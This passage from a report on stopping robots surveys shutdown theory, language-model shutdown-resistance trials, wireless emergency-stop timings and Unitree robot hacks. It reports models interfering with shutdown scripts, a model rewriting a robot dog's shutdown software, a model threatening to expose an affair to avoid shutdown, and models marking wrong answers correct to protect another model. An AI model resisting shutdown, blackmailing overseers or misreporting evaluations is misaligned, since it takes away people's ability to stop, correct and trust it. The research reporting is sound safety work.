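The human and the assistant do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which raises the average to 1.75. The human then knows that any question is about the newer code, so she can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0 without risking a crash. The assistant acts without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they both want the same result.

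An assistant can always defer to the human without losing anything if she knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a version of the example with three operating systems, the assistant does best by always asking when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the full number, it does best by asking about only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

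Letting the assistant communicate more can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which an assistant that always waits would almost never wait if it had one additional message to send. If it can send everything it observes, there is again a best strategy in which it always defers. A robot on a shared radio channel can rarely send all its sensor data, so a better video feed for the supervisor would not necessarily make the robot defer more often.

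In these examples, deferring less is an improvement. Garber and colleagues prove that more information or more possible messages never lower the best result the robot and the human can achieve together. But the proof assumes that both value every outcome identically and coordinate perfectly. A supervisor who sees robots asking for permission less often can't tell from this whether the robots are coordinating well or have the wrong goals.

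### Robots that learn from being stopped

A robot that learns by trial and error raises another difficulty, because it can also learn from being stopped. In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong defined a "safely interruptible" learner as one that eventually learns the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Unlike the robot in *The Off-Switch Game*, which may have a reason to accept a stop, a safely interruptible robot learns nothing from being stopped.

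In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues showed that this is not enough when several robots learn together. They imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he never does so when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, since the penalty for driving too close reduces its reward less than the braking does. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't do so safely, even though his brakes work and neither car has disabled anything.

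The mathematics uses Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from every action in every situation. Interruptions distort the table if each agent sees only its own actions, but not if it can see what all the others did and learns values for their combined actions. For example, suppose two agents each get a point when they choose the same number, 0 or 1, and interruptions force the first to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. If the first agent can't see the second's choice, it learns that 0 is a bad choice because it gets no point for it.

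As a remedy, El Mhamdi and colleagues send every agent a signal after each step indicating whether any agent was interrupted. If one was, all agents discard their data from that step. This could be wasteful in a large fleet. If operators interrupt each of 1,000 robots in 0.1% of steps, independently, the whole fleet would discard its data from about 63% of steps. Robots that learn while they work would also need to receive every signal over a radio link that loses messages. A fleet that learns overnight from recorded data could first match the robots' records to find the steps to discard.

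The proofs also require the agents to keep trying every action in every situation, which they can't do if they obey every interruption from the start. The probability of obeying therefore begins below one and approaches one over time. Under one schedule the paper allows, an agent ignores an interruption at step t with probability c/log t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, it would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed the schedule for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect faster schedules to work in practice. Even so, an emergency stop has to override the learning program from outside rather than rely on this method.

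### Thornley's theorem and Thorstad's objections

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often fail at least one of these requirements.

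In the theorem that has drawn the most direct criticism, the agent can leave the button alone, make it less likely that someone presses it, or make it more likely. Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is on offer.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better result.
- Moving probability between results that it values equally makes no difference to it.
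- It plans ahead by predicting what it will choose at the next step.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

An agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button isn't pressed will therefore try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Suppose a patrol robot values finishing its round at 6 and being shut down at 0. If it leaves the button alone, the probability of a press is 0.5 and the robot's expected value is 3. Reducing that probability to 0.1 raises the expected value to 5.4. When tampering has no downside for the robot, even a tiny preference for staying on is enough to motivate it. A preprint of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the button.

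Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the theorem does not describe an agent that someone has asked to shut down. His dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but once he tells it to drop them, it prefers to drop them. A shutdown request could similarly change an AI's preference, because the request is evidence that carrying on would do harm. An agent that cares about human wishes would also distinguish between obeying a request and tampering with the button after receiving one, which contradicts the last of the six assumptions.

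This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a prediction about every AI. But an engineer still has to make the robot's software respond to a request in this way and then test that it does. The idea that a request is evidence of harm comes from the off-switch game, so it is weaker if the robot is overconfident or the operator is unreliable. The objection also doesn't address what the robot does before anyone makes a request, when it might be able to make the button harder to reach.

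Thorstad's main concern is whether AI systems would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, a much more extreme case than a robot dog that keeps walking. He also responds to the common argument that staying on helps with almost any goal. Staying on may help with one goal, but an agent can have several, and respecting human wishes may be one of them.

Thorstad also rejects an assumption in a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, that an AI is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. If so, then in an unfamiliar situation, every set that favors shutting down has an equally likely counterpart, with two of the rewards swapped, that favors staying on. The more alternatives to shutdown the AI has, the less likely it is to shut down. Thorstad replies that trained models apply what they have learned to new situations, so a model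 that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either.

Thornley proposes building agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths, and so would have no reason to delay their own shutdown. Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in simple grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, while varying the length of the game at random. Thorstad objects that such agents pass up coins they could have collected by extending the game, and that this loss has no upper limit. If a flat battery counts as the end of a run, a delivery robot trained this way might not recharge. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the drawback, which Thorstad calls a "safety tax".

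### Trials with language models

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Each model worked on a short series of math problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, it received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and carry on.

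According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials without an instruction to allow it. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task, and in 2% when told that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

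The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user. This surprised Schlatter and colleagues. It matters for robots because a manufacturer would naturally put a rule about stopping in the system prompt. Even when explicitly told not to, some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials.

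Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind counted anything other than immediately triggering the shutdown as a failure, including looking at files or trying to submit answers early. By this measure, Gemini complied in only 7% of trials without a warning in its instructions and 84% with one. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown took priority over the math and explained how to comply, Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials. The result was the same when the researchers told it they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown under the clarified instructions.

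When DeepMind moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers, all three models complied every time, even without the clearer instructions. The most likely explanation for the earlier failures is therefore that the models were trying to finish their task. In many cases, they may also not have taken the shutdown seriously. In a third of the failures without a warning, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

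A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot repeated the test with o4-mini. The model interfered in about 15% of 100 trials under the original instructions and in none of 100 under instructions modeled on DeepMind's.

A reader who replied to DeepMind's post argued that even a model that obeys a clear instruction may have worked out that avoiding shutdown helps with its task. He added that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a model might find. Another participant answered that the experiment showed only models trying to complete a particular task, not a general tendency to preserve themselves. DeepMind says resistance could reappear in a modified environment.

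A robot that keeps going because its instructions were unclear can hit a person just as hard as one that is trying to survive. The experiments show that clear instructions help a great deal, but such instructions can't replace a physical stop. Even 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, about 12 of 4,000 robots using the same model could resist a single stop order, or many more if a shared cause, such as a confusing message, affected them all.

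Researchers have since tested some later models in a different situation. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes trials in which a model had to assess another model that would be shut down if its score was too low. Gemini 3 Pro marked wrong answers as correct and gave elaborate technical justifications. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal I Can't Say That* (2026) attributes the study to Potter and colleagues at UC Berkeley and suggests that training against causing harm may have made the models treat deleting another AI as harm. An operator who relies on one AI to report which robots need stopping would have to check those reports against another source.

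These trials don't show how often the later models would resist their own shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any record of an AI agent at work into a shutdown test, which could make it easier to test new models on realistic tasks.

### The robot dog and its button

The closest evidence about robots comes from Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*. Palisade, which also ran the math-problem trials, gave a language model control of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room. The model could see through the dog's camera and send it movement commands. The room had a big red button labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would shut the robot down at its next action.

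When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes interfered, for example by changing the software that would have carried out the shutdown. It interfered in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made interference less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

Ten physical trials are too few to give a reliable rate. Three out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the physical robot may have behaved like the simulated one. Palisade's summary doesn't name the model, which matters because the math-problem trials found very large differences between models. The result shows that this can happen on a real robot, but not how often it would happen on another one.

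It also depended on how Palisade had set up the button. The button worked through software that the model could change, and the shutdown did not take effect until the next action, which gave the model time to interfere. On a robot, an ordinary hard-wired emergency stop would have cut power to the motors even if the model had rewritten every file on the computer. Palisade's trials therefore do not show that an AI can defeat a hard-wired emergency stop.

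The same problem can arise with a watchdog. If the AI can change the program that sends the heartbeats, it can make the program keep sending them. Boston Dynamics' exchange of numbers would not prevent this, because the altered program could still give the right replies. The decision to renew the robot's permission to move therefore has to be made somewhere the AI cannot alter, even if the timer has its own circuit.

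A humanoid with an active safe state is harder to protect because its stop button can't simply cut the battery power. The stop that Ding and colleagues built relied on the humanoid's ordinary onboard computer. If an AI model ran on that computer and had permission to change its software, the humanoid would have the same weakness as the robot dog. A separate controller that the AI couldn't access could lower the humanoid to the ground and then cut the power.

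Even a perfect stop circuit works only if someone presses the button. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. A robot's AI may be able to prevent a shutdown more simply, by driving the robot away from the person trying to reach the button.

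## Measured stopping times over wireless links

After someone presses a stop button, the robot keeps moving while the command crosses the radio link and then while it brakes. Researchers have timed both delays in laboratories and test fields, mostly with single robots that they had fitted with a stop receiver.

### How a safety message crosses an untrusted network

A safety engineer can't verify every access point and antenna between a stop button and a robot, and radio conditions change from minute to minute. The usual solution is to treat the network as a "black channel" that may do anything to a message, and to put all the checks into the devices at either end. If those devices catch every error, the engineer doesn't have to validate the network itself. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (2022) lists the errors the checks have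 to cover: messages that are lost, repeated, delayed, corrupted, out of order or delivered to the wrong device, inserted messages that don't belong, and ordinary data that is mistaken for a safety message.

Under PROFIsafe, an industrial protocol, a safety controller on the wall might supervise a robotic pallet truck by sending it a stream of short messages that mean "no stop requested". Each message has a sequence number, so the truck can tell if one is missing, repeated or out of order. Each also has a checksum, which the controller calculates from the contents and the truck recalculates to check for errors. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly garbled message passes about once in 4.3 billion times. The truck also runs a watchdog timer that restarts only when a valid new message arrives.

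When someone presses the button, the controller changes the next message to "stop". If the message gets through, the truck brakes at once. If the network loses that message and every later one, the watchdog timer expires and the truck brakes anyway. The network can therefore add no more than the watchdog time to the stopping time.

According to the *Testbed* paper, the underlying standard recommends that communication account for less than 1% of the dangerous failures allowed for the whole safety function. PROFIsafe can support safety integrity level 3 (SIL 3), which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. At that level, communication should cause less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

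With a watchdog, a bad radio link causes false stops instead of missed ones, and a short watchdog timeout causes many. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (Melnyk, Tesfay and colleagues, 2018) describes factory systems that send a message every 4 to 8 milliseconds and typically have watchdog timeouts below 30 milliseconds. In its simulations, two safety devices shared a Wi-Fi network with 5 to 50 augmented-reality devices. When devices competed for the channel under the ordinary rules, the average delay stayed within the 8-millisecond limit if there were few other devices, but the longest delay always exceeded it. When the access point gave each device its turn and put safety traffic first, no safety message was late. The simulations used an older generation of Wi-Fi, but they show why average delay is a poor guide to whether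 a safety link will deliver every message on time.

*Converging Safety and Security* (2026) describes a newer design that uses IO-Link Wireless, a short-range radio for sensors and switches. Each 5-millisecond cycle has three slots, so a device can retry a lost message within the cycle. A gateway then repackages the safety data and sends it to the safety controller over a second wireless network, either 5G or Wi-Fi. The gateway ends one protected connection and starts another, so engineers presumably have to trust it in a way they don't have to trust the radio.

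In ordinary robot software such as ROS 2, the networking layer can request acknowledgements and resend missing data, which makes delivery more likely. But *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) points out that there is no systematic way to predict how long this takes over a poor wireless link. A stop order sent this way may arrive eventually, whereas a safety protocol stops the robot after a fixed time.

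### Timing a stop at the power switch

*Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a 50-kilogram tracked rescue robot with a wireless emergency stop that costs less than €90 in parts. The handheld button sends its state about 20 times a second over two short-range radio links and about nine times a second over LoRa, a slower long-range radio. If nothing arrives over any link for 300 milliseconds, the stop circuit cuts power to the motors.

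The team switched the circuit 1,000 times in each of five settings:

| Setting | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Line of sight, 12 m | 8 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ms | 113 ms |
| Through a closed glass door, 12 m | 8 ms | 62 ms |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ms | 128 ms |
| Line of sight, 12 m, LoRa only | 249 ms | 268 ms |

Fabian and colleagues connected the handheld unit to the power output of the stop circuit to detect the voltage change directly, rather than relying on an acknowledgement. The measured delays therefore include the time taken by the radio, receiver, microcontroller and electronic power switches. This setup would also have revealed a switch that failed to respond.

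The researchers timed the power coming back on, although an emergency stop depends on cutting it. After a cut, leftover voltage drains slowly through the measuring circuit, which would have made the cut look slower than it was. The 300-millisecond watchdog could also have cut the power on its own, making a lost command look as if it had arrived. The researchers argue that "on" and "off" messages take the same time to transmit. That is reasonable for the radio, but the test doesn't show how quickly the circuit removes power from running motors, or how long the tracks then take to stop.

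The longest delays matter more than the averages. Behind the pillar, the average switching time was the same as in the open, but the slowest switching took almost four times as long. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, Athena travels 19 centimetres during the 128-millisecond delay through the stone wall. LoRa alone leaves little margin because its messages are about 110 milliseconds apart and losing two in a row triggers the watchdog.

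### An earlier kill switch for drones

*Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a system they built for the US Army Research Laboratory that lets one person disable any of eight drones, or all at once. Each drone carries an extra radio, microcontroller and battery, which can cut power to the flight controller (the computer that keeps the drone in the air) even if the controller has failed. The drone then crashes, which the laboratory prefers to having it fly away.

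Marshall and Everson report that in a bench test with all eight units, orders took effect "within a fraction of a second", even when the operator disabled all of them together, but they give no more precise figure. Confirmations took longer because when all eight units replied at once, the ground station might receive only about four of the replies, apparently at random. The station repeats the order 6.7 times a second and each unit replies each time, so the missing confirmations arrive eventually. If each reply has a 50% chance of getting through, the operator has a 78% chance of hearing from all eight units within five rounds, or three-quarters of a second. A disabled unit appears to be still on until its confirmation arrives.

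A confirmation can also come too early. In a test with a real drone on the ground, the flight controller lost power in a fraction of a second, but the rotors kept spinning for about 2.5 seconds because the circuits driving the motors had a separate power supply. The kill-switch unit confirms the kill as soon as it opens its relay, so the operator could see a confirmation while the rotors were still turning.

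Marshall and Everson also drove one unit up to 664 metres away in a truck. The link dropped out several times, for up to a few seconds, until they adjusted the antenna. Losing the link does not disable the drone, so a kill order sent during a dropout would not have taken effect until the link returned. Athena, by contrast, stops whenever its radio fails. It can stand still safely, but a drone with the same rule would crash whenever the link dropped out briefly. The tests did not include a drone in flight.

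### The robot that kept its last command

Bu, Bremers and colleagues put two remote-controlled, wheeled trash barrels in New York plazas and described the work in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024). A hidden operator had to hold down a button to drive a barrel and let go to stop it. During early testing, a robot went out of radio range just before the stop command reached it. Its motor controller kept applying the last command it had received, so the robot kept driving. Releasing the button couldn't stop it because the stop command had to travel over the same lost radio link.

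The team solved this with a watchdog on the motor controller board. The operator's system now sends commands continuously, even when the speed is zero. If the board receives none for one second, it shuts down the motors regardless of the last command, and someone has to reset it.

Bu and colleagues write that software can do nothing once the link is down. This is true of software on the operator's side, but a program on the robot's own small computer could also have detected the lost connection. The motor board is still the better place for the timer, because the timer then works even if that computer freezes. With the fix, the robot can still drive uncontrolled for up to one second, or 1.5 metres at 1.5 metres per second. Bu and colleagues also suggest discarding old commands that pile up during a delay, so that the robot doesn't carry them out late.

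### Moving between access points

On a large site, a robot that leaves the range of one access point has to connect to the next, and it may be out of contact during the switch. Beuster, Cammin and colleagues (2024), in *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop*, measured this gap for an emergency-stop device using IO-Link Wireless. They connected the radios by cable and weakened the signal electronically to imitate distance, so they could repeat each measurement 300 times under the same conditions.

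The device always reconnected in about half a second when the signal was good. When the signal was barely strong enough to connect, reconnecting took 2.9 seconds on average and 5.9 seconds at worst. The safety checks added only about 25 milliseconds.

Moving from one access point to another (a handover) took about a tenth of a second longer than reconnecting. The device has to close the old connection before it opens the new one, and both access points use the same channels to set up connections. At the weakest signal that Beuster and colleagues consider reliable for handovers, 99% of them took less than 0.95 seconds. Even with a stronger signal, a few took up to about 2.6 seconds.

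Athena's 300-millisecond watchdog would run out during each of these handovers, so the robot would stop every time it crossed between areas. With a one-second watchdog, it would keep moving through almost all of them. A truck that changed access points 200 times a day would still stop falsely once or twice a day, and after a real loss of contact it could drive for a second before braking. Wi-Fi and 5G hand over differently, so designers can't use these times for either.

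Beuster and colleagues suggest fitting two radios so that a device can make the new connection before it drops the old one. Another option is to schedule handovers for when the robot is somewhere safe.

### Why a humanoid can't simply lose power

A pallet truck stays upright when its motors are off, but a humanoid needs its motors to hold its legs in position. Its feet can push against the floor but not pull on it. When it walks, its weight regularly moves beyond the foot it is standing on, and it stays up only because the other foot lands in time. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, which is safe for many machines but hazardous for a humanoid in mid-step, because its joints give way and it falls.

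A humanoid's active safe state is standing in balance, but it can fall before reaching that state if it stops too abruptly. Ding and colleagues, whose Siemens work cell uses a Unitree G1 humanoid, explain that a hard halt can disturb the robot more than its balance software can correct. With both feet on the floor, the robot can slow down quickly, but on one foot it has to finish its step first. The shortest safe stop therefore depends on where the robot is in its stride when the stop command arrives, and people nearby need enough space for the slowest case.

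In the Siemens cell, the humanoid moves small cubes between two stations in an area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a row of infrared beams, guards the open side. If someone breaks a beam, a safety controller orders a stop over Wi-Fi using PROFIsafe. Ding and colleagues list the time each step takes:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
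| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configured setting |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Message crosses the Wi-Fi link | 30–39 ms | Measured |
| Robot's computer receives the order | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measured on video |

The steps take 0.37 to 1.12 seconds in total, and Ding and colleagues give the worst case as about 1.1 seconds. That figure assumes the Wi-Fi works normally. The watchdog allows up to 192 milliseconds for the message, and a message that took that long would raise the worst case to 1.27 seconds.

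The difference matters because engineers use the stopping time to position the light curtain. Its distance from the hazard is S = KT + C, where K is a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, T is the total stopping time, and C allows for how far a person can reach through the beams before the curtain detects them. Even without C, the distance is 1.8 metres for a stopping time of 1.12 seconds and 2.0 metres for 1.27 seconds. Both distances are longer than the shorter side of the cell, and a robot walking towards the curtain would need even more room.

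Ding and colleagues also tested link failures while the robot was moving. They switched off the access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its network cable and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot came to a standstill without falling, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. They say this matches the watchdog time plus the mechanical stopping time, but those add up to at most about 1.2 seconds, roughly 0.1 seconds less than the slowest trial.

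Twelve successes are encouraging but still compatible with a true fall rate of up to about 22%. The robot also stayed within range of one access point, so the trials included no handovers. Ding and colleagues have left the full stopping-distance measurements and the rate of false stops to a follow-up study.

### What Siemens could not certify

To certify a safety function, engineers must estimate how often it will fail dangerously. Ding and colleagues compare their cell with a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines, in which two monitored contactors cut the power. The estimate for that whole system, from button to contactors, is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 15,500 years of operation.

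For the humanoid cell, established methods can produce such an estimate only up to when the stop order leaves the safety controller. After that, the order depends on an ordinary onboard computer and the manufacturer's walking and balancing software. No one has established how often these fail dangerously. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because existing methods assume a safe state that needs no energy or computation. They timed the robot's part of the stop but could not certify it, and they had no safety standard specific to industrial humanoids to certify it against.

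They also could not firmly assign a stop category. The halt looks most like category 1, but they have not verified whether or when the robot removes power from its motors. If it never does, the risk continues after the stop. A pallet truck with its power off stays where it is, but a humanoid still using power to balance could fall an hour later because of a sensor fault.

A safety-rated computer on the robot would make it possible to certify that the robot receives the stop order, but the balancing software would still be uncertified. Until someone can establish that software's failure rate, the practical protection is to limit the robot's walking speed and keep people far enough away that it can't fall on them.

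### Predicting whether a humanoid can still stop

If a stop can itself cause an accident, it helps to know in advance when one would succeed. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to estimate this continuously. Three of the four Siemens researchers behind the humanoid cell also contributed to this work.

The team recorded a G1 picking up an object, carrying it and putting it down. They replayed the recordings in simulation, triggered a stop at many moments, and noted whether the robot reached a stable standing pose without falling or hitting anything. They trained the network on these results, adding examples from the situations it had rated worst. In simulation, this network identified 87.9% of the moments when a stop would fail, compared with 78.3% for a network trained on a similar number of evenly spaced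 examples.

Most of the failures in this task were collisions rather than falls. The robot's legs were still, but its arms hit something as they moved to the standard stopping pose, because the stopping program did not account for the surroundings. The risk was therefore highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. Ordering a humanoid to stop while its hands are inside a machine could cause the collision that the operator wants to prevent.

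On five new runs with the real robot, the network recognized 94.1% of the moments when a stop would fail, and gave a false warning in 30% of the moments when a stop would have worked. It could be less reliable on floors with more grip. In a simulation with more friction than usual, the share of unsafe moments it recognized fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot's feet gripped harder and the robot tripped as it slowed down.

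Sun and colleagues argue, unconvincingly, that more than 99% accuracy on unsafe states would satisfy SIL 2, one level below SIL 3. They reached 99.4% only in simulation, with a setting that also misjudged 38% of safe states. And a safety integrity level concerns how often the entire safety function fails, including its hardware, but a classification score doesn't measure that failure rate. Ding and colleagues say that a monitor like this can reduce the risk but cannot by itself support certification.

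*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using the prediction to choose how the robot stops. If a standing stop looks feasible, the robot attempts one. Otherwise it switches its motors to damping, so that they resist movement as it goes down. In simulation, the standing stop worked from 96.4% of nearly 180,000 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. It worked more than 94% of the time at speeds below 2 metres per second, but was much less reliable between 2 and 3 metres per second. The robot fell after stopping in only one of 14,793 runs.

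The robot attempts a standing stop only if two separate estimates have both been favorable for five consecutive control steps (0.1 seconds). In a test on movements like those used in training, this rule wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed. It also rejected about 10% of the stops that would have succeeded. Each of those rejections means an unnecessary fall, whereas a wheeled robot would only halt unnecessarily. With unfamiliar movements, requiring the two estimates to agree still let through 18.5% of the failures.

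Long and colleagues also tried to stop a real G1 150 times, 30 times during each of five movements. The three easiest movements to stop had one to three failures each, and the hardest had 28. For the remaining movement, the paper reports one failure in one place and a 50% failure rate in another. The team did not record the robot's posture, so they used the estimates they were testing to work out which attempts had failed. The trials therefore can't independently show how accurate those estimates are, but they suggest that some movements are far harder to stop than others.

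### How much of the delay is radio

The tests timed different parts of the stop, so their totals aren't directly comparable:

| Robot | Time for the order to take effect | Watchdog if the link fails | Time for motion to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athena rescue robot | 8–33 ms on average, 128 ms at most; 268 ms at most with LoRa only | 300 ms | Not measured |
| Army drone | "A fraction of a second" | None | About 2.5 s for the rotors |
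| Trash barrel | Not measured | 1 s | Not measured |
| Siemens humanoid | 65–120 ms, including detection | 192 ms | 0.3–1.0 s |

The humanoid is the only robot with a full breakdown of its stopping time. In its slowest normal case, Wi-Fi takes 39 of 1,120 milliseconds, or about 3.5%. The sensor, controller and onboard computer take another 7%, and the mechanical stop takes 89%, so a faster radio would hardly help a robot like this stop sooner. Even if the message took the full 192 milliseconds that the watchdog allows, Wi-Fi would account for only 15% of the total.

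The result is similar for a wheeled truck as long as its link works. Braking from 1.5 metres per second at 1 metre per second squared takes 1.5 seconds and 1.1 metres. A Wi-Fi delay of 39 milliseconds adds only 6 centimetres to the stopping distance.

If the link fails, the watchdog setting can add as much to the stopping distance as the brakes do. The truck travels at full speed until the watchdog times out, then averages half that speed while braking. A 0.75-second watchdog therefore adds as much distance as the braking, which takes twice as long. The one-second setting that would keep most robots running through a handover adds 1.5 metres, which is more than the braking distance.

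These times also exclude how long the supervisor takes to notice the problem and reach the button. Fabian and colleagues consider even Athena's slowest radio delay comparable to a human reaction time, but a supervisor who isn't already watching the right robot would take longer to react.

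## Communication routes that remain after a robot is disconnected

A manager who wants to isolate a suspect robot will probably start by switching off the Wi-Fi, but the robot may have several other links. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu describes attacks on Unitree's humanoid robots through Bluetooth, local Wi-Fi, LoRa radio and the internet. Qu works for the security research firm Darknavy, and his team examined the G1, the model in the Siemens work cell.

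The G1's handheld remote control uses the LoRa link. According to heise's *39C3*, this link is unencrypted, and the Darknavy team used it to control a robot they had never had physical access to. Unitree replied that it could fix this only in its next generation of hardware. A stranger with a suitable radio could therefore still control an existing G1 after its owner had switched off every access point in the building.

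Accessories can add communication links too. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes robot vacuums that communicate with their base stations over insecure Wi-Fi. An intruder could have used the flaws to send the devices malicious updates. CISA lists only older firmware as affected, but anyone isolating such a vacuum would still have to deal with the base station.

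A radio can also stay on after a device appears to have shut down. In 2022, Classen and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt showed that recent iPhones keep their Bluetooth, near-field and ultra-wideband chips powered after the owner turns the phone off. Apple does this so that people can find lost phones and use digital keys when the battery is low. The researchers found that the Bluetooth chip would accept altered firmware, so an intruder who already had deep access to the phone could in principle run malware on it while it looks off. The feature is part of the hardware, so no software update can remove it.

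That research concerned phones, but a robot's radio chips can also have their own processors and firmware. A robot's screen showing Bluetooth as off may mean only that the main computer sent the chip a command to switch off. Cutting the main computer's power doesn't guarantee that a radio is off either if the radio has a separate power supply, as the US Army's drone kill switch did.

### From one robot to the next

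At GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, Darknavy demonstrated that one compromised robot could take over another. OODA Loop reports that the first robot used short-range radio to infect a second one that was offline, so the second robot's radio must still have been on. If a manager disconnects a suspect robot from the Wi-Fi but parks it beside the others, it may still be able to reach them by radio.

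The evidence for this demonstration comes from press accounts. Qu's abstract describes taking over a robot by short-range radio but doesn't mention the attack spreading from one robot to another, so it is hard to judge how reliably it spreads.

Two other teams have found flaws with the same potential. In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in four Unitree models that gave an intruder complete control of the robot. They warned that an infected robot could find and take over others in range without human help, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports that nine days later Unitree said it had fixed most of the reported problems and would soon release an update.

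In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published another set of flaws, this time in the G1. Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that Laflamme gained full control from Bluetooth range without pairing with the robot, and could also make it join a Wi-Fi network of his choice. Switching off the building's Wi-Fi would not have prevented this, because an intruder nearby could have provided another network. Laflamme showed that one G1 could pass the attack to the next, but he tested this on only two robots in one room, and it is unknown how far the attack would spread in a hall with dozens of them.

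Unitree has fixed at least part of the problem. Its cloud service used to unlock a robot's secret key for anyone with a Unitree account, but in July 2026 the company added a check that the account belongs to the robot's owner. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity agency's record of the Bluetooth flaw, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. No firmware fix had been confirmed by the end of August, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. This version reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it himself, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

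An intruder may also lock out the operator. In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, Qiao (2025) describes watching Qu take over a Unitree humanoid. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller, then rushed at Qiao swinging its fist. The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, has a flaw that lets someone on the local network cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no reported fix as of December 2026. An isolation plan that begins by ordering the robot to turn off its own radios may fail against such an intruder, so at least one method has to work even if the robot doesn't carry out the operator's commands.

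### Routes through the manufacturer's servers

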